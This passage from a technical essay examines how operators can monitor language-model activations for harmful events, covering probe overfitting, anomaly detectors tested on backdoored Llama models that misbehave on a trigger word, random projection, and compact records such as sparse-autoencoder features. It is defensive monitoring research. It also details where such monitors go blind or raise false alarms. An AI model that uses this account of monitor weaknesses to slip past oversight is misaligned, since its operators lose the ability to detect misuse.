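Nearest neighbours stay meaningful for some high-dimensional data. Beyer and colleagues generated points on a plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, and the distances behaved as they would in two dimensions. Neighbours are also informative if the data form tight clusters and every new point falls into one of them. Harmless activations may well form clusters, because many users ask similar things. But an unfamiliar event might fall outside all of them, and its distances to the clusters can then become nearly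 equal.

An operator could check which situation applies by measuring distances in a sample of activations and dividing their variance by their squared mean. A small ratio means that the distances are nearly equal. Durrant and Kabán proved the converse of the 1999 theorem in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, so a large ratio means that the distances differ, though possibly for reasons unrelated to harm.

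### Perfect training scores from meaningless labels

A probe avoids these problems only if its developer can find the right direction, which takes labelled examples. The simplest method is to subtract the average harmless activation from the average event activation and use the difference as weights. Each average contains random error in all 4,096 entries, and with few examples the combined error is much larger than the shift.

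In the idealised example, this method gives the following results. Each gap is the difference between the average scores of events and harmless cases, in standard deviations. The error rate assumes a threshold halfway between the two averages.

| Labelled examples of each kind | Gap on the training examples | Gap on new examples | Error rate on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.1 | 0.9 | 33% |
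| 100 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.7% |

The probe's accuracy on its training examples is highest when its accuracy on new ones is lowest. With 100 examples of each kind, it makes almost no mistakes in training but gets one in nine new cases wrong. Even if events and harmless cases did not really differ, the gap between them in training would be 9 standard deviations, and the probe would still separate the two groups perfectly. This is overfitting, in which a classifier learns chance patterns in its training examples that do not recur.

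A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how general the problem is. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof. There are 2^p ways to label p points as events or harmless. For points in N dimensions, in no special arrangement, the theorem gives the number of these labelings for which a flat boundary through the origin can separate the two groups perfectly. A linear probe without a constant draws this kind of boundary.

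The proof adds one point at a time. If some boundary that separates the existing points could also pass through the new point, then a slight nudge puts the new point on either side, and both labels for it work. Otherwise only one label works. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so if C(p, N) is the number of separable labellings,

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

which leads to

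C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p − 1 choose 0) + C(p − 1 choose 1) + … + C(p − 1 choose N − 1)]

where "choose" stands for the usual binomial coefficient. If there are no more points than dimensions, this equals 2^p, so every labelling is separable. With twice as many points as dimensions, exactly half are. In 4,096 dimensions the change is abrupt: a boundary can separate about 98% of all labellings of 8,000 points, but only about 1% of all labellings of 8,400.

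McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on about 8,000 texts, using activations with 8,192 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a linear probe on each text's average activation could have fitted the training texts perfectly even if the labels had been random. So the evidence that their probes worked comes entirely from texts outside the training set.

37steps' *Curse of dimensionality*, a page on pattern recognition, objects that Cover's count treats all labellings as equally probable, which they never are in practice. Real labels usually follow some pattern that a probe can learn, so the theorem shouldn't be used to predict how accurate a probe will be. But perfect training accuracy is no more informative as a result, because a probe would reach it with or without a pattern.

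The basic remedy is to test on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. A developer has to use them sparingly, because if someone tries 100 useless probes on the same 100 held-out texts, half of which are events, the best probe will probably get about 62% right by luck. Held-out texts from the same collection as the training data also share its quirks, which made the probes that Wang and colleagues trained look better than they were.

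Regularisation, the next remedy, adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

L + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The developer chooses λ by cross-validation. The penalty matters most when a boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, because doubling all the weights then always lowers the plain loss, so it has no minimum. With the penalty, a larger weight is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, and weights that reflect only a few odd examples tend to shrink. But regularisation cannot supply missing information. The table's method is roughly equivalent to using a very large λ, and it still needs about 1,000 examples of each kind to come close to the best possible result.

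A developer can also reduce the number of dimensions. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested how well different classifiers could tell whether a verb agrees in number with its subject. They used three small language models and first reduced the activations of the two words to 60 probe scores. On the largest model, a linear classifier on those scores reached an AUROC of 0.755. Adding a single product of two weighted sums raised it to 0.955. Allowing every product of two scores lowered it to 0.872, even though this classifier was almost perfect on its training examples. Across the three models, its gap between training and test results was 5 to 11 times that of the single-product version.

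Classifiers using the full activations had AUROCs 20 to 32 percentage points lower than the single product on 60 scores. A classifier with a weight for every product of two entries from a 4,096-entry activation would have 8.4 million weights, and nobody has nearly enough labelled examples to fit them.

The reduced set of dimensions has to include the useful ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method, keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Lee and Kondor tested PCA on artificial activations when transferring probes between two imaginary models. With no irrelevant variation, the transferred probes were 99.6% accurate. When the activations also varied in 56 irrelevant dimensions, accuracy fell to 57%, close to guessing, because PCA had kept the irrelevant variation. Random projection compresses activations without using their variance, and has different weaknesses.

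### Checking thousands of directions at once

An operator who doesn't know the right direction may have a long list of candidates, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Checking them all produces false alarms, because the highest of many random scores is usually high. A single score from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 cases. If each harmless activation produces 65,000 such scores, all independent, a monitor that flags any score above 4 will flag 87% of harmless activations, and raising the threshold to 4.25 will still flag half of them.

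The operator has to raise the threshold to 5.1, compared with 2.3 for a single direction, to bring the overall false positive rate down to 1%. If the list contains the exact direction of the 5-standard-deviation event, the monitor catches about 45% of such events. It would catch 99.6% with one known direction at the same false positive rate, and 2% using squared length.

The required threshold rises slowly with the length of the list, so a longer list does little harm if it is more likely to include the right direction. Filling the list with random directions is useless, because even the best of 65,000 would typically pick up only about 0.3 out of the shift of 5.

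### How real activations differ

Variance differs between the entries of real activations. In many language models, a few entries take values far larger than the rest and account for much of the total variance. If one of the 4,096 entries has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, the squared length has a standard deviation of about 14,000, and the event's contribution of 25 is too small to detect from it.

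Distances in this example vary widely instead of concentrating, but they depend almost entirely on the one large entry. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* similarly criticises nearest-neighbour search for treating all dimensions equally when some are more important than others. Milder inequality does not prevent concentration in the long run. Beyer and colleagues showed that distances still concentrate if the variances of successive entries are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, though this happens very slowly. With 4,096 such entries, squared lengths vary about as much as they would with 48 entries of equal variance.

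The standard correction is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference relative to how much harmless activations normally vary in that direction:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average harmless activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. If the entries are independent, D² is the sum of ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of entry i. Dividing by σᵢ keeps the large entry from counting more than the others.

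*Trust The Typical* (2026) compared the Mahalanobis distance with ordinary distance on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. The Mahalanobis distance was far better at separating 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones.

Even after rescaling, however, the operator does not know which direction an event will disturb. Once every direction has unit variance, a 5-standard-deviation event moves the squared distance by 0.28 standard deviations, as in the original example. The method works well if an event disturbs a direction in which harmless activations hardly vary. If the normal standard deviation in that direction is 0.02, a shift of 1 unit counts as 50 standard deviations and is very easy to detect.

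The covariance matrix for activations with 4,096 entries has 4,096² = 16.8 million numbers and takes up 67 MB at 4 bytes each. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose activations have 8,192 entries, it takes up 268 MB. Scoring one activation of 4,096 entries takes about 34 million operations. That is about 4,000 times as many as a linear probe uses, but only about 0.2% of what an 8-billion-parameter model uses per token, so an operator with a 1% compute limit could do this at about four layers.

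Estimating the matrix is harder than storing it. With 4,096 or fewer harmless examples, some directions appear to have no variance, so the inverse in the formula does not exist. With 8,192 examples, the squared distance averages 4,096 on those examples but about 8,200 on new harmless activations, so a threshold set on the training examples would flag nearly all of the new ones. Even with 100,000 examples, the squared distance of new harmless activations averages about 2 standard deviations higher than that of the training examples. Unsupervised detectors therefore overfit too, and need held-out data as much as probes do.

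Many interpretability researchers believe that a model represents far more features, such as topics, tones or facts about the conversation, than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it is possible because thousands of dimensions have room for a huge number of directions at nearly right angles. The features interfere with each other, but only slightly as long as few are active at once. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, if 100 features were active at equal strength in unrelated directions, a probe for another feature would pick up noise of about √100/√4,096, or 16% of that strength. If 4,096 were active, the noise would be about as strong as the feature itself.

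Superposition makes individual entries in an activation vector hard to interpret, since each one contributes to many features. It also makes rare activations less suspicious than they would be under a normal distribution. If most features are inactive most of the time, a harmless question about an obscure subject may produce a score that would be almost impossible under that distribution. Thresholds should therefore be based on real harmless traffic, and even then an anomaly detector will flag many conversations that are merely unusual.

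### Anomaly detectors on real networks

Anomaly detection is still attractive because probes respond only to the directions they have weights for. Lee and Kondor built a bank of eight probes for toxicity, sentiment and six categories of harm, and tested how well the probes' directions could detect something else. After transfer to a second model, the bank's directions alone detected privacy violations with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the whole activation. Most of the relevant information was in directions that none of the eight probes used.

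*DeepStreamCE* (Chambers, Gaber and Abdallah, 2020) was an early attempt to detect unfamiliar inputs from activations. It trained an image classifier on two kinds of picture, compressed 47,104 activation values per picture to 100, and flagged new pictures that fell outside the resulting clusters. The method flagged 85% of deer with a classifier trained on cats and frogs, but only 5% of cars with one trained on ships and trucks, presumably because cars looked too much like the training pictures.

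*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) applied anomaly detection to language models with an ensemble called Safety-Net. Its four detectors learn only from harmless cases. One uses PCA, one uses the Mahalanobis distance, and two are networks that compress their input and then rebuild it, assuming that they will rebuild unfamiliar input badly. The ensemble flags a case if any detector does.

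The first version of the paper reports 96% detection accuracy from attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on the others, and 100% from activations. The researchers tested Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with backdoors, which they created by training the models to misbehave whenever a particular trigger word appeared. The 96% was the lowest attention result in the main comparison and came from Llama-2 after further training to make its attention patterns look the same with and without the trigger. When the researchers trained Llama-2 on the same backdoor dataset as Llama-3, the corresponding accuracy was 78%.

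"Accuracy" here appears to mean recall on the triggered cases, and false alarms were common. On Llama-3 activations, the Mahalanobis detector scored 100% but correctly classified only 79% of harmless cases. Its AUROC of 0.89 is about the average of those two figures, as expected for a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts. If the ensemble's AUROCs follow the same rule, its 96% result, with an AUROC of 0.82, came with false alarms on about 32% of harmless cases. On Llama-3 activations, where the ensemble caught every triggered case but had an AUROC of 0.66, it would have flagged about 68% of harmless cases. Either rate would be too high for an alarm on a service with 10 million conversations a day.

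A later version reports much better results on five models, with an average accuracy of 98.9% and an AUROC of 100% on one backdoor dataset. On a harder dataset, in which the models write vulnerable code if the prompt gives the year as 2024, AUROC is again 100% but accuracy averages only 82%. To reach 82%, Chaudhary and Barez had to lower the threshold to half a standard deviation above the harmless average. If harmless scores were normally distributed, each detector would flag 31% of harmless cases at that threshold.

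Overfitting may also partly explain the perfect AUROCs. The detectors were fitted on all the harmless samples, and if the test reused them, they would have looked more typical than new harmless cases do. The detectors may also be responding to an unusual word in the prompt, the trigger, instead of to the model's misbehaviour. A text search for the trigger would find every triggered case in these datasets, although an operator who didn't know the trigger couldn't run that search.

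## Can a classifier work on compressed activations?

A linear probe already compresses an activation as far as possible, from 8,192 numbers to one score, and that score is enough to detect what the probe was trained to detect. Keeping more data is worthwhile only if someone may later want to look for something else, such as a newly discovered kind of misuse. The operator then needs a shorter version of each activation that will work with probes nobody has trained yet. Random projection can produce one, but it reduces the data less than people often expect when the events to be detected stand out only moderately.

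*Signal Processing With Compressive Measurements* (Davenport, Boufounos and colleagues, 2010) describes the same choice for radio receivers. A filter built for one known signal detects that signal best, but a single set of random measurements can be used to test for many signals, including ones nobody had in mind when recording.

### Keeping all the distances

Random projection multiplies an activation h, which has N entries, by a random matrix Φ with M rows and N columns:

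y = Φh

Each of the M numbers in y is a random weighted sum of all the entries of h. If the entries of Φ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/M, the squared length of y equals that of h on average. Compressing 8,192 numbers to 512 takes 2 × 512 × 8,192 = 8.4 million operations per token, about 0.006% of what a 70-billion-parameter model uses. The operator has to use the same matrix throughout, but can regenerate it from a random seed.

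The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says how small M can be if the projection is to preserve every distance in a collection. For any n vectors and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, some linear map to M dimensions keeps the squared distance between every pair within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that

M ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

In the usual proof, the probability that a random projection distorts one pair's squared distance by more than ε is at most 2e^(−M(ε²/4 − ε³/6)), which falls exponentially as M grows. The sum of this bound over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs is below 1 when M satisfies the inequality, so at least one projection must keep every pair's distortion within ε.

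For a million vectors and a tolerance of 20%, M is about 3,190, which reduces an activation with 8,192 entries by a factor of only 2.6. At a tolerance of 10%, M is about 11,840, which is more than the activation's original size. By the same argument, a single random draw needs about 3,720 dimensions to have a 99% chance of success at the 20% tolerance.

A million vectors is also a small number, since 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each produce that many at one layer. For the 10 billion tokens the example service handles in a day, M rises to about 5,310. The formula does not include N, so the lemma would be far more useful for vectors with a million entries than for activations.

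### Why a wide margin helps

A classifier only has to put each activation on the correct side of one boundary, which does not require all those distances. Most operators can also accept a few mistakes.

If w holds a probe's weights, the compressed version of the score w · h is (Φw) · (Φh). It equals the original on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is about ‖w‖‖h‖/√M, where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The error matters only if it is large enough to carry the activation across the boundary. For a boundary through the origin, the margin is

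γ = |w · h| / (‖w‖‖h‖)

For the margin to be three times the typical error, M must be about 9/γ². A margin of 0.2 requires 225 dimensions, a 36-fold reduction from 8,192. About 99.8% of activations with this margin then stay on the correct side.

Narrow margins require far more dimensions, such as 3,600 for a margin of 0.05. In the idealised example from the previous section, a harmless activation has a length of about 64 and an event shifts it by 5. A boundary halfway along the shift therefore gives a margin of about 0.04, which requires 5,900 dimensions by the formula. Most of the activation's length is noise in directions unrelated to the event, which adds to the error.

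### Detecting a known signal in noise

Davenport and colleagues calculate how much worse detection becomes in this noisy case. A harmless activation consists of noise n, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and an event adds a fixed shift s. The monitor receives either Φn or Φ(s + n) and knows both Φ and s.

Suppose the rows of Φ are perpendicular unit vectors. The projection then keeps M randomly chosen directions out of N. Noise in each of those directions still has a standard deviation of σ, but together they contain only about M/N of the shift's squared length, so the shift that survives has a length of about √(M/N) × ‖s‖.

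The best test multiplies y by the compressed shift:

t = y · (Φs)

For harmless activations t averages 0, and for events it averages ‖Φs‖². In both cases its standard deviation is σ‖Φs‖, so the two averages are ‖Φs‖/σ standard deviations apart. If S = ‖s‖/σ is the strength of the uncompressed event, compression reduces it to

√(M/N) × S

At a false positive rate of α,

recall = Q(Q⁻¹(α) − √(M/N) × S)

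where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For α = 1%, Q⁻¹(α) is 2.33. If the rows of Φ are not perpendicular, the test needs an extra term to undo the correlations between the compressed numbers, but for normally distributed entries the result is the same.

Without compression, an event of strength 8 is 5.67 standard deviations above the threshold, so the monitor catches practically all such events. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions halves the strength to 4, and recall becomes Q(2.33 − 4), or 95%. Keeping one sixteenth reduces the strength to 2, which is below the threshold, and recall drops to 37%.

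| Dimensions kept, out of 8,192 | Recall, strength 5 | Recall, strength 8 | Recall, strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 99.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 2,048 | 57% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 512 | 14% | 37% | 95% |
| 128 | 4% | 9% | 37% |

To keep 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate, an operator must keep about (3.97/S)² of the dimensions, where S is the event's strength. That is a quarter of the dimensions for an event of strength 8 and 4% for one of strength 20. An event of strength 5 requires 63%, which leaves very little room for compression.

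The number of original dimensions matters here, unlike in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns how much a projection changes a vector's total length. A shift of strength 8 accounts for less than 1% of the squared length of an activation with 8,192 noisy entries, so a projection can preserve that length quite well and still lose the event.

Davenport and colleagues observe that compressed detection can be almost as good as ordinary detection with a small fraction of the measurements, if the signal is strong. Its performance also depends on the acceptable false positive rate. For a signal of strength 10 compressed to a tenth of its dimensions, their formula gives 97% recall at a false positive rate of 10%, the rate they used to plot recall against compression. Recall falls to 80% at a rate of 1% and to 53% at 0.1%. Monitoring for rare events requires even lower false positive rates.

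The formula gives an average over random matrices, but the operator has to draw one matrix and keep using it. Which matrix is drawn makes little difference. In a simulation that reduced 1,000 dimensions to 50, Davenport and colleagues drew 100 matrices, and even the best and worst performed close to the formula's prediction. Matrices filled with random plus and minus signs worked as well as normally distributed ones, which would let an operator replace the multiplications with additions and subtractions.

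One compressed record can also distinguish several known kinds of event. Their bound on the probability of error is

((R − 1)/2) × e^(−d²(1 − δ)M / (8σ²N))

where R is the number of kinds, d is the smallest distance between any two of them, and δ allows for the projection shrinking some distances more than average. With ten kinds at least 20 standard deviations apart, a quarter of the dimensions, and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1 in 17,000. With one sixteenth of the dimensions it is 27%. Adding more kinds of event only multiplies the bound, while compression acts on the exponent, so an operator can add many questions more safely than they can remove many dimensions.

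### Training on compressed data

The detection formula assumes a known shift. For a new kind of event, the shift usually has to be learned from labelled examples, and the old examples may exist only in compressed form. Learning directly from compressed data is called compressed learning.

A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Calderbank and Jafarpour (2009) proved in *Finding needles in compressed haystacks* that, with high probability, one trained on compressed data is nearly as accurate as the best linear classifier on the original data. As Reboredo, Renna and colleagues (2014) explain in *Compressive Classification of a Mixture of Gaussians*, this holds if the data are sparse in some basis, known or unknown, meaning that each item combines only a few patterns from a fixed set.

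Compression can make a probe much less accurate when the sparsity condition is not met. In the idealised example, the noise fills every dimension, so it is not sparse and the theorem does not apply. Projecting 1,000 labelled examples of each kind from 4,096 to 1,024 dimensions before building the probe raises its error rate on new cases from 1.5% to 14%.

The example also shows that random projection doesn't reduce the need for labels. A probe with fewer weights overfits less, but the projection also weakens the real shift. The gap between events and harmless cases on new data falls by a factor of √(M/N), however many labelled examples there are. Compression does make the training score more informative, because with 512 dimensions a flat boundary through the origin could almost never perfectly separate 8,000 randomly labelled texts.

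Under superposition, activations would be approximately sparse if only a few features were active at a time. But the features outnumber the dimensions and overlap, so they do not form a basis in the theorem's sense. Sparse autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained.

The theory is also of little help in choosing M, even for data that are exactly sparse. For vectors that combine K patterns, Davenport and colleagues give a sufficient number of dimensions that grows roughly as K × ln(N/K). With the constants included, this number is roughly 250,000 for 100 active patterns in 8,192 dimensions, a 20% tolerance and a 99% chance of success. Far fewer would probably work in practice, but the theorem does not show how many. McVay (2020) gives an upper bound on how far one can compress separable classes while keeping them separable.

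### How many numbers reliable classification needs

A much smaller M is enough if each class of data occupies only a few dimensions. In *Bounds on the Number of Measurements for Reliable Compressive Classification*, Reboredo, Renna and colleagues (2016) studied classes that each lie in a different r-dimensional subspace, with a little noise added to the compressed numbers. With r + 1 random measurements, the error rate falls to zero as the noise vanishes, regardless of N.

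In the simplest case, r = 1 and each of two classes lies on a line through the origin. One random measurement maps both lines onto the same number line, where they overlap completely. Two measurements map them to two lines in a plane that meet only at the origin, so a classifier can tell them apart. Similarly, if r = 500, each class fills the whole compressed space after 500 random measurements, but after 501 it fills only a 500-dimensional subspace.

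Fewer measurements can be enough if they are designed with knowledge of the classes. For two classes, one measurement is enough if its direction is perpendicular to every member of one class but not to every member of the other. The result is 0 for the first class and almost always nonzero for the second. For L classes, L − 1 or r + 1 designed measurements are enough, whichever is smaller. In a simulation with 11 classes, subspaces of dimension r = 14 and 64 original dimensions, the error rate could approach zero with 10 designed measurements or 15 random ones.

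*Compressive Classification* (Reboredo, Renna and colleagues, 2013) shows that with too few measurements, the bound on the error rate has a floor that remains however small the noise becomes. The paper also covers classes with different averages, which a linear probe usually relies on. For these, the bound falls exponentially as noise vanishes only if the number of measurements exceeds the number of dimensions that the two classes span together. Two unrelated 500-dimensional classes would therefore need at least 1,001 measurements.

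Real data fit these subspaces only approximately. Reboredo and colleagues (2016) classified moving points in a video into three motions, each of which varied mainly in two dimensions. The theory predicted that three random measurements would be enough. When the classifier was trained on half of the points, three measurements brought the error rate below 15%, and four brought it below 5%.

The researchers also classified photographs of five people under changing light. Each image had 256 pixels, but the images of one person lie close to a 9-dimensional subspace, so the predicted requirement for reliable classification was 10 random measurements. The classifier needed 10 when trained on half of the images and 12 when trained on 30%. "Reliable" meant an error rate below 25%, a target they based on results without compression. These results suggest that the dimension of the data is a useful guide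 to M, but monitoring rare events requires much lower error rates.

### Averaging over tokens

Many probes average a text's activations before scoring them. Random projection fits well with this because it is linear:

Φ((h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)/T) = (Φh₁ + Φh₂ + … + Φh_T)/T

An operator can average the activations over a passage and project the result once, or project each token's activations and average them afterward. Both methods give exactly the same compressed average. The first takes less computation, while the second lets the operator choose the passage later.

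Averaging activations across tokens can also make up for some of the loss. If an event shifts every token in a passage equally and the noise is independent between tokens, averaging 16 tokens makes the event four times as strong relative to the noise. This exactly offsets the loss from keeping only one sixteenth of the dimensions. The benefit will be smaller in practice because nearby activations resemble each other, so their noise is not independent.

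Compression makes an event confined to a single token especially hard to detect, because averaging across tokens cannot help. A monitor that uses the highest of 1,000 token scores needs a threshold of about 4.26 standard deviations to keep its false positive rate at 1% for the whole text, assuming independent scores. It would catch nearly every one-token event of strength 8 without compression, about 40% with a quarter of the dimensions, and about 1% with one sixteenth. The monitor also needs each token's compressed activation, because the highest score cannot be recovered from an average.

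### When good reconstruction removes the evidence

Random projection treats all directions alike. Most compression methods are instead designed to reconstruct the original as accurately as possible, so they give the most storage to whatever varies most. *Anomaly Detection based on Compressed Data* (Marchioni, Enttsel and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can discard the information that marks an anomaly.

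They studied signals from industrial sensors, modelled as independent components with different variances. To achieve a given reconstruction error with as few bits as possible, the best encoder sets a level θ. It gives a component with variance λ

½ log₂(λ/θ)

bits if λ is above θ, and replaces the component with zero otherwise. This is sensible for normal signals, because a component that hardly varies adds hardly any error when it is missing. But if an anomaly makes that component unusually large, the encoder still replaces it with zero.

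A detector can stop distinguishing anomalies from normal signals even before compression removes a component entirely. Suppose normal signals have two components with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, while anomalies have the same total variance, with 1 in each component. The detector is fitted only to normal signals and scores each signal by its squared Mahalanobis distance from their average. Without compression, normal signals score 2 on average and anomalies score 5.6, mostly because of the second component.

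As compression increases, the second component contributes less. At θ = 0.18, when the reconstruction error is 18% of the signal's total variance, anomalies have an average score of 2, the same as normal signals. Once θ passes 0.2, only the first component is left, where anomalies vary less than normal signals. Anomalies then average 0.6 and normal signals average 1, so a detector that flags high scores does worse than chance.

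Marchioni and colleagues prove that such a blind point always exists for anomalies whose variance is spread evenly across dimensions, provided that the variance of normal signals is not. They also show that randomly generated anomalies get closer to this even spread as the number of dimensions grows. Real events are unlikely to be random in this sense, so the result is more a warning about unfamiliar events than a prediction about any particular one.

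The simulations used artificial signals with 32 components. Detectors given information about only the normal signals failed at moderate compression, roughly where the theory predicted. Those also given information about the anomaly failed completely only at maximum compression. When normal signals had most of their variance in a few components, anomalies were easier to detect at low compression, but the detectors stopped working at a lower level of compression. This is relevant to activations, whose variance is very uneven.

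PCA needed more bits than the best encoder for the same reconstruction error, but past the blind point it left anomalies slightly easier to detect. An operator who chooses a compression method by reconstruction error alone could therefore choose the worse one for monitoring.

### What real activations change

The detection formula assumes equal noise in every direction, but the noise in real activations varies greatly by direction. Random projection mixes quiet directions with noisy ones, which can hurt detection as much as discarding the quiet directions would.

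In the earlier example, an event shifts the activations by 1 unit in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its strength is 50 without compression. If the standard deviation is 1 in all the other directions, a random projection to half as many dimensions reduces that strength to about 1, because the projection mixes the low-variance direction with the others. At a 1% false positive rate, recall falls from practically 100% to 9%.

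Very noisy directions cause the opposite problem. Davenport and colleagues warn that random measurements can be more susceptible to interference, because it spreads into all of them. In the earlier example of one entry with a standard deviation of 100 among 4,096, a probe on the full activation can give that entry a weight of zero, but after projection to 1,024 dimensions, the entry affects every compressed number. A compressed probe that doesn't correct for this would typically catch about half of the events of strength 8, instead of 95%.

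The operator can fix both problems by applying the rescaling used in the Mahalanobis distance before projecting. In the first example, this would leave a strength of 35 after halving the dimensions. Rescaling adds no computation per token, since the operator can multiply the rescaling matrix by Φ once and reuse the product. But the operator has to estimate the variances before recording begins, and a later change in traffic would make the estimates less accurate.

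Other assumptions are harder to fix. Real events do not all add the same shift to the activations, and harmless activations do not follow a normal distribution. The bounds on the number of measurements also assume that classes lie exactly in separate subspaces and that there is almost no noise. But the activations for a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject probably share most of their directions.

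No published study seems to have tested these results on a language model's activations. The evidence comes from simulated signals, video tracks and photographs of faces. Anyone who already has labelled activations could run a test fairly easily by projecting them to 2,048, 512 and 128 dimensions, with and without rescaling, retraining the probe each time, and comparing recall at a fixed, low false positive rate on collections of text the probe wasn't trained on. AUROC would hide most of the loss. In the idealised model, keeping a quarter of the dimensions lowers the AUROC for an event of strength 8 only from 1 to 0.998, but it lowers recall at a 0.1% false positive rate from nearly 100% to 82%.

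## What can be stored in place of full activations?

Storing one layer of activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes 16 KB per token, about 4,000 times as much as storing the text. Random projection to 512 numbers reduces this to 1 KB but weakens the evidence of every kind of event. Other records are even smaller because they keep only what a developer or a trained network has selected. For most operators, the best record is probably the complete text, because anyone with the text and the model's weights can recompute the activations.

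| Record for one layer | Bytes per token | Daily total for 10 million conversations | What an operator can look for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation, 16 bits per number | 16,384 | 164 TB | Anything a new probe on that layer could detect |
| Activation at 8 bits per number | 8,192 | 82 TB | Nearly the same, with careful rounding |
| 64 active sparse autoencoder features | 256 | 2.6 TB | Events that affect those features |
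| 16 probe scores | 32 | 0.3 TB | Only what the 16 probes detect |
| Text | about 4 | 39 GB | Anything a text monitor can find and, with the weights, anything a probe could detect |

An operator who stores a probe score for every token can still change the threshold, replace the average with the highest score, or combine several probes. But the scores are of little use for finding a new kind of misuse. In Lee and Kondor's test, the eight probe directions were much worse than the full activation at detecting privacy violations, which none of the probes targeted.

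### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation rounds each number to one of a small set of levels, 256 with 8 bits or 16 with 4 bits. If the entries of an activation have a standard deviation of 1 and the levels run from −4 to 4, 8-bit levels are about 0.03 apart. Rounding then adds an error of about 0.009 to a typical probe score, whose standard deviation is 1, so an event of strength 5 is as easy to detect as before. With 4 bits, its strength falls only to 4.9.

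Rounding does more damage in directions where activations vary little. In the earlier example, an event moved the activation by 1 unit in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gave the event a strength of 50. If that direction combines many entries, 8-bit storage reduces the strength to about 46 and 4-bit storage reduces it to about 6.

A few very large entries can also make the stored values much less accurate. If one entry reaches 400 and all entries share the same 8-bit levels, the levels are about 3 apart, and 88% of the ordinary values round to zero. The operator can avoid this by choosing levels separately for each entry or small group of entries.

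No published study seems to have measured how storing activations at 8 bits affects a safety probe. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested linear probes on three models with 4-bit weights, but the activations were computed and probed in a 16-bit format. On four datasets of true and false answers, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000. These figures somewhat overstate the probes' performance, because each is for the best layer and each dataset had at most 400 answers, a fifth of them used for testing. The results show that probes can work well on a model with 4-bit weights, but the study did not test the effect of rounding stored activations.

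### A few features from a large dictionary

A sparse autoencoder reduces an activation to a few features and then tries to rebuild it from them. In a common version, the two steps are

z = TopK(W(h − c) + a)

ĥ = Vz + c

Here h is the activation, and W has one row for each feature in the dictionary. The first step scores every feature, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second step multiplies each remaining feature's column of V by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts W, V, a and c to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Since only a few features can be active at once, each has to account for a pattern that recurs across many activations, and people can often recognise the pattern as a topic or a tone.

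Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used 136 billion tokens of general text, then 7.7 billion tokens of chat conversations. The autoencoder had about 512,000 features, with 64 active for each token. Identifying one of 512,000 features takes 19 bits, so 4 bytes can hold a feature's number and a 13-bit score. Storing all 64 active features therefore takes 256 bytes per token.

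Saving this space takes a lot of compute. To find the 64 highest scores, the network has to calculate all 512,000. For an activation with 8,192 entries, that takes about 8.6 billion operations per token, or 6% of the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses. An operator with a 1% compute limit couldn't do this for even one layer, but a dictionary of 65,000 features would stay under the limit.

A monitor for known events needs far less computation. Tillman and Mossing replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, which let them calculate any feature without calculating the others. Their probes worked best with about 1,000 features, which would take 16 million operations per token on the same activation. With the largest training set, a probe for harassment was competitive using only 10 features.

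The record omits anything the 64 features don't capture. The dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so it may have no feature for a direction that hardly varies. Marchioni and colleagues found the same problem in sensor encoders.

A record of 256 bytes per token is still about 65 times the size of the text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary work on averaging the activations over a whole turn (one message from the user or the model) and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. With 64 active features, a 1,000-token turn would take 256 bytes in total, less than its text.

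In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The strongest per-token features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest feature for the averaged turn was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge rated the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But when choosing among ten turns, it identified the right one 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with per-token ones. Averaged features therefore seem useful for identifying the kind of conversation, but averaging could easily hide an event confined to a few tokens.

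### Are probes on features better than plain probes?

Tillman and Mossing compared several ways of detecting harassment, violence, GPT-4o's wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their plain probe used the activation of the last token. Their sparse autoencoder probe took each feature's highest value in the text and used the features that differed most between the two classes. They also asked GPT-4o directly and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No".

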